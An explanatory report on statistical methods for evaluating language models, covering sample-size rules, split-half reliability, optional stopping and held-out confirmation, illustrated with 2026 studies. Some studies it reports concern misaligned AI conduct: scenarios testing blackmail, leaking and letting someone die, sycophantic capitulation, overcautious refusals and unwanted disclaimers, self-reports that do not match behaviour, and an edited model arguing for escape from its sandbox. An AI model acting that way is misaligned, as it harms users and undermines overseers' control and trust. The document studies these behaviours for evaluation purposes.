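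Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used a minimum-sample rule in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, and for each of the 108 combinations they correlated the model's predictions with its actual behaviour across several conditions. In a test of whether models give in when a user disputes a correct answer, for example, the conditions were school and university subjects.

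The researchers dropped a combination if fewer than three conditions were usable, if the measured behaviour never varied, or if its reliability was below 0.5. Reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that reflects real differences, so below 0.5, most of that variation is noise. They estimated reliability by simulating repeated measurements. They fixed the threshold in advance and applied it only to measured behaviour, so the rule could not favour one prediction method over another.

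An earlier version of the rule required the lower end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold. Blandfort and Pawar abandoned it because it removed precisely measured combinations that had few conditions, and so in effect set a minimum count. The replacement is more lenient, and some poor combinations may pass by chance because the reliability estimate is noisy with only seven conditions, as in two of the evaluations. A correlation across seven conditions also has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant on its own. This weakness is less serious for the study's main results, which are averages over many combinations.

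The rule removed 15 combinations, six because they were too unreliable and nine because the model never showed the behaviour. For instance, five configurations took no misaligned action in 480 runs each of scenarios about blackmail, leaking and letting someone die. A correlation can't be computed when every result is zero, but the zeros are an important safety result, and the paper reports them. An evaluator can leave out a statistic and still report the counts behind it.

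Instead of withholding a noisy score, an evaluator can move it towards the overall average, a method called shrinkage. If true pass rates differ between categories with variance τ², and scores on single items within a category have variance σ², the adjusted score is

w × (category score) + (1 − w) × (overall score), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

If the model's overall pass rate is 70% and true category rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, then w is 0.3 for the category in which the model passed four of nine items. The category's adjusted score is 62%, with a standard error of about 8 points, roughly half that of the raw score. With 97 items, w would be 0.82, and the adjusted score would depend mostly on the category's own data. The mixed models that NIST recommends can estimate both variances from the results.

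A shrunken estimate is, on average, more accurate than the raw score and more informative than a blank, so it seems the better default for a table with many categories. But it works badly for a category that really is unusual. If the model's true pass rate in a category is 44%, shrinkage will make the model look much better there than it is. Such categories are often the ones a safety evaluator most wants to find.

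### Small groups and serious harms

Minimum-sample rules have the same weakness, because the groups with the least data are often minorities and speakers of less common languages. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned 600-item test of translation between English and two languages of Namibia and Angola, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. Each of 11 difficulties, such as negation or forms of politeness, will have at least 30 items. Developers may use 420 of the 600 items to improve their systems. The official ranking will use the other 180, which could leave only about nine for a difficulty that has 30.

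Küpers plans to publish the scores for each difficulty with confidence intervals and a note about the small sample, but to leave them out of the ranking. Nine items would be a poor basis for a ranking. According to the paper, differences below about 3 points on its main translation measure are often indistinguishable from noise on tests of about 180 items. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the corresponding threshold for nine items is about 13 points.

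Küpers calls nine a "working minimum", but seems to have based the number more on the budget than on a target for precision. Ranking on the more usual 20% of the items would have left six per difficulty, so Küpers raised the share to 30%. Writing at least 30 items for every difficulty protects small categories better, because it provides data that a random selection might not. All 600 items will remain available for diagnosing weaknesses.

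Merging small groups can hide a failure in one of them. Omar and colleagues applied their test to ratings of chatbot safety from people in 13 demographic groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four language models passed as substitutes for a rater drawn from the whole pool, but when the researchers tested each group separately, three of the four failed in the Latinx group. The separate tests require at least three ratings per item from every group, so they need far more data.

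For serious harms, the minimum-sample rule should apply to failure rates but not to individual incidents, because a single verified failure is worth reporting however small the sample.

A developer could also abuse the rule by dividing a test into categories too small to report. Publishing a list of withheld results, with the number of items and the reason for each, makes this harder. Blandfort and Pawar provide such a list, so readers can check whether the missing combinations favour the paper's conclusion.

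### Adding data until an effect appears

Some researchers define the minimum sample as the smallest one that gives a significant result. They add items, test again, and stop when the confidence interval first excludes zero. This raises the false positive rate, because each test is another chance for noise to produce a significant result.

If there is no true effect, an evaluator who tests at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 items has about a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result. Five independent tests would have a 23% chance, but these tests overlap because each includes all the earlier data. The chance rises to about 19% with ten equally spaced tests, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is certain to occur eventually.

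Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used such a search to find how many essays are needed to detect bias in AI grading, defined as the average difference between a model's scores and human scores. They began with five essays, computed a 95% interval by resampling, and added five more essays at a time until the interval excluded zero. They ran the search for 200 combinations of model, dataset, grading criterion and prompt, and found an apparent bias in 198 of them, often at the first step. The median number of essays needed was five on ELLIPSE (maximum 85) and ten on ASAP 2.0 (maximum 1,460), two of the three datasets.

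Five essays are too few for this kind of interval. If all five errors have the same sign, every resample contains only errors of that sign, so the interval must exclude zero. For an unbiased grader that is equally likely to score each essay too high or too low, this happens one time in 16, and other patterns have the same effect. The false-positive rate is therefore already above 5% at the first look, and the search could continue for thousands more.

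Most of the biases are nevertheless real, since every model's average bias differed significantly from zero when Kucia and colleagues tested it on the full datasets. The minimum sample size is doubtful, because the point at which a search stops depends heavily on chance. The following results are for Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest model in the study, which received either the names of the grading criteria or full guidelines. The last column shows the result of applying the power formula to the average bias and the spread of errors implied by the paper's figures.

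| Score and prompt | Essays at which the search stopped, in two parts of the dataset | Essays needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Organization, names only | 525 and 25 | about 120 |
| Organization, full guidelines | 155 and 15 | about 40 |
| Overall quality, full guidelines | 515 and 1,460 | about 2,300 |

The two parts of the organization dataset come from different collections of essays, so some of the contrast may reflect a real difference in bias. But a twentyfold difference is little help in choosing a sample size. For overall quality, where the bias was only 0.05 points on a six-point scale, both searches stopped well before the test had 80% power.

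Kucia and colleagues recommend using small sets of human-graded essays to measure a model's bias and correct its scores. They argue that ten essays or fewer are often enough to detect bias in criteria such as grammar, which is right when the bias is large. On ELLIPSE, the model marked grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, which takes only a few essays to notice. Correcting the bias requires more data than detecting it. With ten essays, the 95% interval for the grammar bias would be about ±0.45 points, nearly a full step on a scale scored in half points.

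An evaluator can meet a minimum-sample rule and still inflate the false-positive rate by adding items until a result becomes significant. The simplest remedy is to fix the final sample size in advance. An evaluator who wants the option to stop early can use a stricter threshold each time they check the results. With five checks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but the maximum sample has to be about 23% larger than a fixed sample with the same power. Stopping when the confidence interval reaches a chosen width is much safer than stopping when it excludes zero, because the decision then depends mainly on how noisy the scores are rather than on whether they show an effect.

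### The status of NIST AI 800-2

Official US guidance on reporting benchmark results is still at an early stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results. It is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The practices are voluntary, so the document would not require anyone to withhold a result because the sample was small.

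NIST accepted comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which important practices were missing from the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents. The draft was probably not final by July, when the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial public version.

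## Split-half reliability as a check on a test

A split-half check measures how well two halves of the same data agree. This is a more direct test of how far a result can be trusted than a minimum-sample rule, which uses the amount of data as a rough guide. Psychologists and educational testers have used the method for about a century, and it needs no new runs if the evaluator has kept the result for every item.

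### From two halves to one number

To check a ranking of models, the evaluator takes five steps:

1. Divide the items at random into two halves.
2. Score every model on each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores across the models.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the correlations, because any one division may be lucky.
5. Correct the average for the fact that each half is shorter than the whole test.

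Suppose the 20 items that models A and B attempted were one half of a 40-item test, and that three other models also took it.

| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 55% |
| B | 55% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 70% |
| E | 45% | 50% |

Model A leads model B by 15 points in the first half of the test and trails by 5 in the second. But model D ranks first in both halves, and the correlation between the halves across the five models is 0.73.

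That figure is the reliability of a 20-item test, meaning the share of the variance between models' scores that reflects real differences between them. Write T for the variance of the real differences and E for the variance of the chance error in a half-test score. The correlation between halves is then r = T / (T + E). The full test has twice as many items, which halves the error variance, so its reliability is

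T / (T + E/2) = 2r / (1 + r).

For r = 0.73, this gives 1.46 / 1.73, or 0.84. The general version is the Spearman-Brown formula. If a test has reliability ρ, a test K times as long has reliability

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Solving for K gives the length needed to reach a target reliability ρ*:

K = ρ*(1 − ρ) / ( ρ(1 − ρ*) ).

To reach a reliability of 0.90, a 50-item test with a reliability of 0.60 needs K = (0.90 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.10) = 6 times as many items, or 300. The first 50 extra items would raise its reliability to 0.75, while going from 300 to 600 would raise it only from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula assumes that the new items are comparable to the old ones and as independent of each other as the old ones are, so adding 250 variants of the same few templates would help much less.

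Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, also covers Cronbach's alpha, which in effect averages over every possible division into halves. For M items it is

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − Σσ_j² / σ_X²),

where σ_j² is the variance between models on item j and σ_X² is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the two variances in the fraction are equal and alpha is 0. If models that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the totals vary much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1.

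A correlation across five models is very uncertain. The 95% interval for 0.73 runs from about −0.43 to 0.98. Repeating the split a thousand times would not narrow the interval, because it adds no models. With 25 models, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.87.

A high correlation is also weak evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. If one half contains harder items, every model scores lower on that half, but the correlation stays the same. A test can therefore rank models reliably even when each model's generalized accuracy is uncertain by several points.

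### Splits of items, attempts and models

The same arithmetic applies to other ways of dividing the data, which test the stability of different things.

| Split | Quantity compared between halves | What high agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Each model's score | The ranking would probably hold on other items of the same kind |
| Attempts | Each item's result | The results would probably recur if the same models ran the same items again |
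| Models | Each item's difficulty or other properties | These properties don't depend much on which models took the test |

Evaluators can easily mistake agreement between repeated attempts for evidence that a ranking would hold on other items. If five models each made 100 attempts at the same five items, two halves of the attempts would agree almost perfectly, but five other items might rank the models differently. Splitting by item can also mislead when items share a source, such as a template. If variants of a template appear in both halves, the halves agree partly because they contain nearly the same questions, so all variants of a template should go in the same half.

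In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred models the same questions in several languages and estimated each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the difficulty rankings in any two languages had an average correlation of about 0.5, but the correlation for how sharply questions separate models was only about 0.1. Noisy estimates could have produced such a low figure, so they estimated both properties again within each language, using two separate halves of the models, and found strong agreement between the halves. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation, and the questions probably do separate models differently once translated.

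### The noise ceiling

A noisy measure cannot correlate strongly with anything, even if the underlying quantities are closely related. If two measures have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and their errors are independent, the observed correlation is on average

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

The square root of the product of two measures' reliabilities is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the measures could be expected to show. If both have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship will appear as a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator who finds a weak correlation therefore needs to know the ceiling before concluding that the two things being measured are unrelated.

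Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) faced this problem in *The Illusion of Robustness*, which studies how irrelevant text affects a model's answers. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed little. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. But on the 10% of questions where it lost most, its accuracy fell by 26 points after adjusting for noise, and gains on other questions offset much of that loss.

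On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between different models' changes on each question was 0.00. Either the added text affects each model on different questions, or the measured changes were mostly noise. Noise was a serious possibility because Zhang and colleagues ran each question only 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it. For a model that passes a question half the time, the measured change has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

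They therefore randomly split each model's attempts in half, computed the change on each question separately for each half, and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. The table gives averages over 200 random splits, with the Spearman-Brown correction applied in the last two columns.

| Benchmark | Average half-test correlation | Corrected to full length | Lowest model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
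| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

On MMLU-Pro, the noise ceiling is at least 0.75 for every pair of models. If the true correlation between two models were 0.30, the observed correlation would still be at least 0.22. The observed average is zero, so the models really are sensitive on different questions.

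Zhang and colleagues describe the reliabilities on the other benchmarks as comparable, which is too generous for some models. On GPQA-Diamond, the corrected reliabilities for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 0.36 and 0.48. A true correlation of 0.30 between those two would appear as about 0.13. With 190 questions, an observed correlation has a margin of error of 0.14, so a result near zero for that pair would be inconclusive.

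Both halves also use the same ten passages of made-up words, so the check shows only that the changes recur with that text. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 other kinds of irrelevant text, such as random web pages, the changes on MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.37 between one kind of text and another. Which questions are fragile seems to depend partly on the text.

Noise can also inflate a correlation if the same noise enters both measures. Zhang and colleagues examined whether the questions GPT-5.4 initially answered inconsistently were also those that changed most. The correlation was 0.66 on a log-odds scale when they computed both quantities from the same attempts, but 0.21 when they used separate attempts. The noise ceiling for the comparison using separate attempts was about 0.43, so the true correlation is probably around 0.5.

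### Stable scores without a stable ranking

The models with the lowest reliabilities in the context study tended to be those whose answers hardly changed. On GPQA-Diamond, the added text changed Mistral-Large-3's accuracy by an average of 11 points per question after allowing for noise, and its half-test correlation was 0.89. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 1 point and 0.22. Two such models can have similar amounts of noise and still differ this much in reliability, because even a little noise can hide real differences when they are small.

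*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) is a more extreme case. It compared the ratings of language models acting as judges with people's ratings, and expressed their agreement as an angle. At 0° a judge's ratings rise and fall exactly with people's, and at 90° they are unrelated. (For a single criterion, the cosine of the angle is the size of the correlation.) On one dataset, 40 judges rated 405 answers to health questions in three Indian languages. On another, five judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight. The researchers randomly split each dataset's items 200 times.

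| Dataset | Number of judges | Average change in a judge's angle between halves | Correlation of judges' angles between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 40 | 2.2° | about 0 |
| Everyday questions | 5 | 2.3° to 2.5° | 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the criterion |

The angles were equally steady on both datasets, but the ranking of judges repeated on only one. On the health questions, all the judges were between 85° and 90°, so none agreed with people much more than chance. Their angles had a standard deviation of 1.6°. The 95% interval for a single judge was 6.3° wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6°. Chance error alone would therefore produce about as much spread, so almost none of it can be attributed to real differences between judges.

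Mukherjee and colleagues therefore don't rank judges by angle on that dataset. They still report that six of the 40 agree with people significantly more than chance, after correcting for the number of tests. That finding also looks fragile. When they repeated the test within each half, about six judges passed every time, but the two halves agreed on which ones hardly more than two random selections would. They attribute this to the small size of the halves. That is probably part of the reason, but judges that really agree with people should still have passed in both halves more often than chance would predict.

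The stable ranking on the everyday questions also has a weakness, because it covers only five judges. The 0.97 is still convincing with so few judges, but the 0.74 could have arisen by chance with no real agreement between the halves.

A test's reliability depends on which models it compares. Suppose a test measures each model's score with a standard error of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. If the evaluator keeps only the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability falls to 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, even though the items and the standard error are the same. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the test would need to be about 20 times as long to reach a reliability of 0.90 among the leading models. A benchmark's developer could raise the published reliability by adding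 a few very weak models.

Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a single overall reliability figure can be misleading on a saturated test, where the best models pass nearly every item. The test may have high reliability because it separates weak models well, even though it can hardly distinguish the best ones. An evaluator who wants to rank leading models should compute reliability for those models alone.

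It also helps to convert the reliability ρ back into points using the standard error of measurement, σ√(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the chapter treats models within 3.2 points of each other as liable to swap places. That threshold is slightly too low, because the gap between two models contains the errors of both. The standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, so a gap has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant.

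### Testing a questionnaire on fresh runs

A high reliability can also come from the way the researchers chose the items. If they start with a large pool and keep the items that correlate best, some of those items will have correlated well only by chance, and the reliability computed from the same data will be too high.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, guarded against this by splitting the runs. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about how language models behave, such as whether they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers nobody wanted, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. Using runs 1 to 15, he selected 100 of the 240 items that ask for a direct rating and grouped them into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha for the traits was between 0.930 and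 0.974. Recomputed on runs 16 to 30, which had played no part in the selection, it was between 0.931 and 0.972. (Researchers also use halves to search for an effect in one and test it in the other, which serves a different purpose.)

The second set of runs was a fairly easy test because it nearly duplicated the first. The models answered so consistently that their scores on each trait correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. The selection could still have depended on the particular 25 models, and new runs of the same models can't test for that.

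Contreras tested this separately by leaving out one developer's models at a time and repeating the analysis. Each time, at least 90% of the items stayed with their original trait. But without OpenAI's four models, the pattern of items that defined verbosity had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original, on a scale where 0.95 counts as equivalent. The verbosity trait may therefore partly reflect how OpenAI's models differ from the rest.

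### Flaws that both halves share

The questionnaire also shows that a measure can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to. Contreras collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers on the five traits. If the questionnaire measured behaviour, models that describe themselves as cautious should have looked cautious to the raters. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

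Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low average correlation between those ratings and the models' self-descriptions. Contreras split each model's ratings in half many times and found reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, which put the highest observable correlation for each trait between 0.55 and 0.78. The observed average is far below that range. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet their correlation with self-description was −0.14. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.40, closer to its maximum of about 0.56. With only 25 models, the interval for each trait is wide, so the average is stronger evidence than any single trait.

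Splitting the items or the runs could not have exposed the problem, because both halves would consist of models describing themselves. The same applies to any flaw that affects the whole test. If the answer key is consistently wrong, the errors will raise or lower the same models' scores in both halves. If some models saw the questions during training, they will lead in both halves. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter notes that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be measuring such contamination very reliably.

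Agreement between judges has the same limit. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on the everyday questions, model judges' ratings of how natural the language was correlated with each other about as strongly as people's ratings did, with averages of 0.356 and 0.357. The correlation between model and human ratings was only 0.207. The model ratings seem to reflect a shared standard that differs from people's, so adding more model judges would make the scores more reliable without bringing them fully into line with human judgement.

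An evaluator who suspects a particular flaw can split the data to test for it instead of splitting at random. For example, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. If it has this bias, its verdicts will conflict when it is shown every pair of answers in both orders. Contreras's study made a similar comparison between direct ratings and items that described a situation and gave four possible responses. Models' scores on the two kinds of item should have agreed for the same tendency, but the average correlation was −0.07.

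## Confirming a finding on data held back from the search

Evaluators also split their data to avoid mistaking chance differences for real effects. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and looks for side effects by comparing the old and new versions on 100 kinds of prompt. If the fine-tuning changed nothing, testing each kind at the 5% level will flag about five, and the chance of at least one flag is over 99% if the tests are independent. Each flagged difference will look credible on its own, and someone can usually think of an explanation for it.

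The remedy is to divide the data before looking at it. The evaluator searches the discovery half as freely as they like and writes down each hypothesis, including its direction. They then test each hypothesis once on the confirmation half. For example, if the new version seemed more evasive about medical questions in the discovery half, it must also be more evasive about them in the confirmation half. A difference that arose by chance has a 2.5% probability of reaching significance again in the same direction. The average number of false findings therefore falls from five to 5 × 0.025, or about 0.1, and only about 12% of such searches end with any.

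Holding data back works only if the hypothesis is fixed before the evaluator looks at the confirmation half. If the evaluator sees a disappointing result there and then drops a few odd prompts or switches to another measure, they are searching again, and that half can no longer confirm a finding.

### Correcting for the number of tests

An evaluator who can list every candidate in advance can instead use all the data and demand stronger evidence from each test. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. The simplest method, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 5% threshold for p-values by the number of tests. Holm's method, from 1979, is never stricter and usually accepts more findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops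 at the first one above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i/m. It finds the last position where the p-value is at or below this threshold and accepts every result up to that position. Here are both methods applied to ten invented tests, the last four of which have p-values of 0.20 or more.

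| Position | p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Six results pass an uncorrected 5% test, five pass Benjamini-Hochberg, three pass Holm and two pass Bonferroni.

Holm's method limits the probability of even one false positive among all the tests (the family-wise error rate) to 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted findings (the false discovery rate) to 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related. A team that accepts 100 findings under Benjamini-Hochberg should expect up to five to be false. That is tolerable in a list of leads for further study, but a developer who plans to announce a single finding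 would do better with Holm.

Both methods require the number of tests, which is rarely known in an open-ended search. A researcher who reads through transcripts and notices that a model has become oddly formal can't say how many other oddities they would have noticed. If half the data is held back for confirmation, the correction has to cover only the hypotheses tested on that half. Five tests at 2.5% each have a 12% chance of producing at least one false positive, and Holm's method would reduce that to 5%.

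### An automated search for side effects

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates both discovery and confirmation. Its program gives a model the same prompts, grouped by topic, before and after a change to the model. Within each topic, it assigns some prompts to discovery and others to confirmation, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same set. A language model then reads about 20 discovery answers from each version and writes a short description of how the versions differ.

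A second language model, the discriminator, then receives this description with one prompt and answer from the confirmation side. It is not told which version wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original version. The program repeats this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each version.

If the description is useful, answers from the original version should tend to be rated higher than answers from the changed version. The AUC is the probability that a random answer from the original outscores a random one from the changed version, so 0.5 is chance. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings, checks whether the AUC is above 0.5. For N answers, the standard error when there is no difference is about 1/√(3N). The program then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% to all the hypotheses from one set of prompts.

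Because the discriminator is blind, even a very biased one would rate the two versions alike on average if they behaved identically. A poor discriminator therefore reduces statistical power but does not add false positives.

Pope and colleagues studied three changes to small Llama models: training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, editing ten facts in the weights, and making a model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of validated hypotheses, averaged over three runs.

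| Change | Statements about attitudes and traits (135 hypotheses) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model's answers to a conventional yes-or-no questionnaire moved by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. But the program found that the model often turned prompts into psychological questionnaires and drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. The drift is probably a side effect of the ten edits, one of which had changed somebody's place of death to Tirana, the Albanian capital.

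Pope and colleagues also checked that the program can find a known difference. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or a person interested in acquiring wealth, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In all four runs of each persona, the program produced at least one validated description that named the persona, using prompts on other subjects. On average, 65% of these subjects revealed the persona. The figure was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seldom expressed even when told to.

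There is less evidence about false positives. The researchers point to the zero in the table as a sign that the program doesn't invent differences. The average AUC there was 0.50, which makes a widespread change in attitudes unlikely. But the two versions do differ, so comparing a model with an identical copy would be a stricter control, since any validated difference would then be false. The test could also have missed isolated effects. If a single topic had an AUC of 0.59, typical of the differences found in the sentence openings, a test with 400 answers and 135 hypotheses would detect it only a little more than a third of the time.

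Some of the positive findings also depend on the choice of discriminator. When the researchers repeated the study with two other discriminators, all three validated the most differences for the model trained on reasoning and the fewest for the model made to forget Harry Potter. But for the Harry Potter model, the original discriminator validated ten hypotheses, while the other two validated one and two. The ten differences may still be real, since a weaker discriminator can miss subtle ones.

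A validated description can also be partly wrong. Most descriptions combine several differences, and the test shows that the whole text helps to tell the versions apart without showing which parts are responsible. According to one of the more alarming descriptions, the edited model tends to treat a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as a prison and to argue for escape. Its AUC was 0.58 on held-out prompts about sandboxes and 0.49 on other topics. The discriminator may have recognized the edited model by something else in the description. Pope and colleagues did not separately test the broader themes that a language model distilled from the validated descriptions, including one about ethical drift, and they name this as future work.

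A full run of 200 hypotheses costs roughly $18, or about 9 cents each, in fees for the models that write and test them.

### Thirty locked predictions

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used a confirmation set to study how language models label texts. If a text names a famous singer but no occupation, the correct label is "cannot determine", and a model that answers "entertainment" has answered from memory instead of the text. They grouped each of 995 public figures with up to four control names, such as a near-misspelling and an invented name, and put all the names in a group in identical texts. Before collecting any data, they set aside 695 of these groups.

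They explored the other 300 groups and wrote ten predictions for each of three commercial models. They then locked the predictions and the analysis plan, ran the 30 tests once on the held-out groups, and applied Holm's correction. By their count, 29 of the 30 predictions held.

| Predicted effect | Model | Exploration groups | Held-out groups | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous name brings out the remembered occupation | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.6 points | 16.3 points | below 0.001 |
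| Rewarding specific answers makes this more common | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 points | 14.2 points | below 0.001 |
| A famous name raises a job applicant's leadership rating | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.25 | 0.30 | below 0.001 |
| Having once met a celebrity raises the rating | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.042 |
| A famous name raises the rating | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.140 |

The leadership ratings are on a ten-point scale and concern applicants about whom the text says almost nothing relevant.

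The 29 confirmed predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The published results list 11 predictions that an effect would appear, and ten of those held. Another ten predicted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show no effect, and Wang and Song counted them as confirmed because no test was significant. That is weak support, except for the labels that Claude never filled in from memory. The remaining nine concern Gemini and are not listed separately. They presumably also predicted no effect, since Gemini showed almost none on those measures in the full sample.

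The prediction that a famous name would raise GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership rating failed. The effect was 0.36 points in the exploration groups but 0.15 in the held-out groups, with an unadjusted 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.26. The paper's confirmation section labels the effect unconfirmed, but the abstract reports an increase of 0.22 points without that warning. That figure combines both sets of groups, so it includes the data that suggested the hypothesis. The held-out estimate would have been fairer to publish.

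The failure was narrow. The adjusted p-value of 0.140 implies an unadjusted value of about 0.007, because Holm's method multiplies by 20 at that position in a family of 30. This effect would have passed if the family had contained only the 11 predicted effects, but Wang and Song couldn't shrink the family after seeing the result without losing the benefit of the lock. When a study is being planned, each prediction of no effect added to the family makes the correction harsher for the other predictions, and an equivalence test would suit it better.

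Effects that researchers select because they look large tend to shrink on new data. Excluding two safeguards whose effects mirror the first row of the table, six of the nine effects were smaller in the held-out groups and three were larger. GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership ratings shrank the most, with both effects falling by about half.

### What splitting costs

Each half of the data gives a noisier estimate than the whole. If a test on the full sample has 80% power, the true effect is 2.80 standard errors. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, so the same effect is 1.98 standard errors in each half, just above the significance threshold of 1.96. The power in each half is 51%, and the chance of reaching significance in both, in the same direction, is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. To raise that chance to 80%, the evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many items.

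Some of this loss is a tradeoff for a much lower false-positive rate. An effect that doesn't exist passes both halves with a probability of 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%. A single test on the full sample would be equally strict with a threshold of 3.23 standard errors, and its power would then be about 34%. The single test is therefore better for a hypothesis that the evaluator had before seeing the data. It uses all the information at once, whereas the split discards a real effect whenever one half falls short, even if the other half is very strong.

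The same holds for a list of hypotheses fixed in advance. With 100 hypotheses, a full-sample test with Bonferroni's correction has about 25% power to detect each real effect, roughly the same as the split. If none of the effects is real, the full-sample test produces 0.05 false findings on average, compared with 0.125 for the split.

When a hypothesis was found by searching the data, a single strict test can't replace confirmation on separate data, because no threshold is known to be strict enough when nobody can count what the search might have turned up. It is then worth holding back half of the data to confirm the finding.

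### Unequal splits and cross-fitting

The two parts do not have to be the same size. The table shows how the split affects the power to detect an effect that the full sample would detect with 80% power.

| Discovery share / confirmation share | Significant in discovery | Significant in confirmation | Significant in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 51% | 51% | 26% |
| 30% / 70% | 34% | 65% | 22% |
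| 20% / 80% | 24% | 71% | 17% |
| 10% / 90% | 14% | 76% | 11% |

An even split is best if the effect has to be significant in both parts. But a search only has to suggest hypotheses, which it can do without a significance test. Pope and colleagues run no test on the discovery side, so once the program has a description, only the power on the confirmation side matters. It then makes sense to hold back more than half of the data for confirmation, as Wang and Song did with 70%. If the discovery part is very small, however, the search will mostly pick up noise, and the evaluator will use up the confirmation data testing bad hypotheses.

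Cross-fitting uses every item for both searching and testing. The evaluator splits the items into two parts, searches in part A and tests in part B, then swaps the parts. This works well when the search is a fixed procedure that ends in a score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompt wordings on 100 items and reports the best score. If the model's true pass rate is 50% with every wording and the results are independent across wordings, the best score will be about 58% on average. With cross-fitting, the evaluator picks the best wording on the first 50 items and scores it on the other 50, then reverses the roles and averages the two held-out scores. The expected result is 50%, and all 100 items contribute to it.

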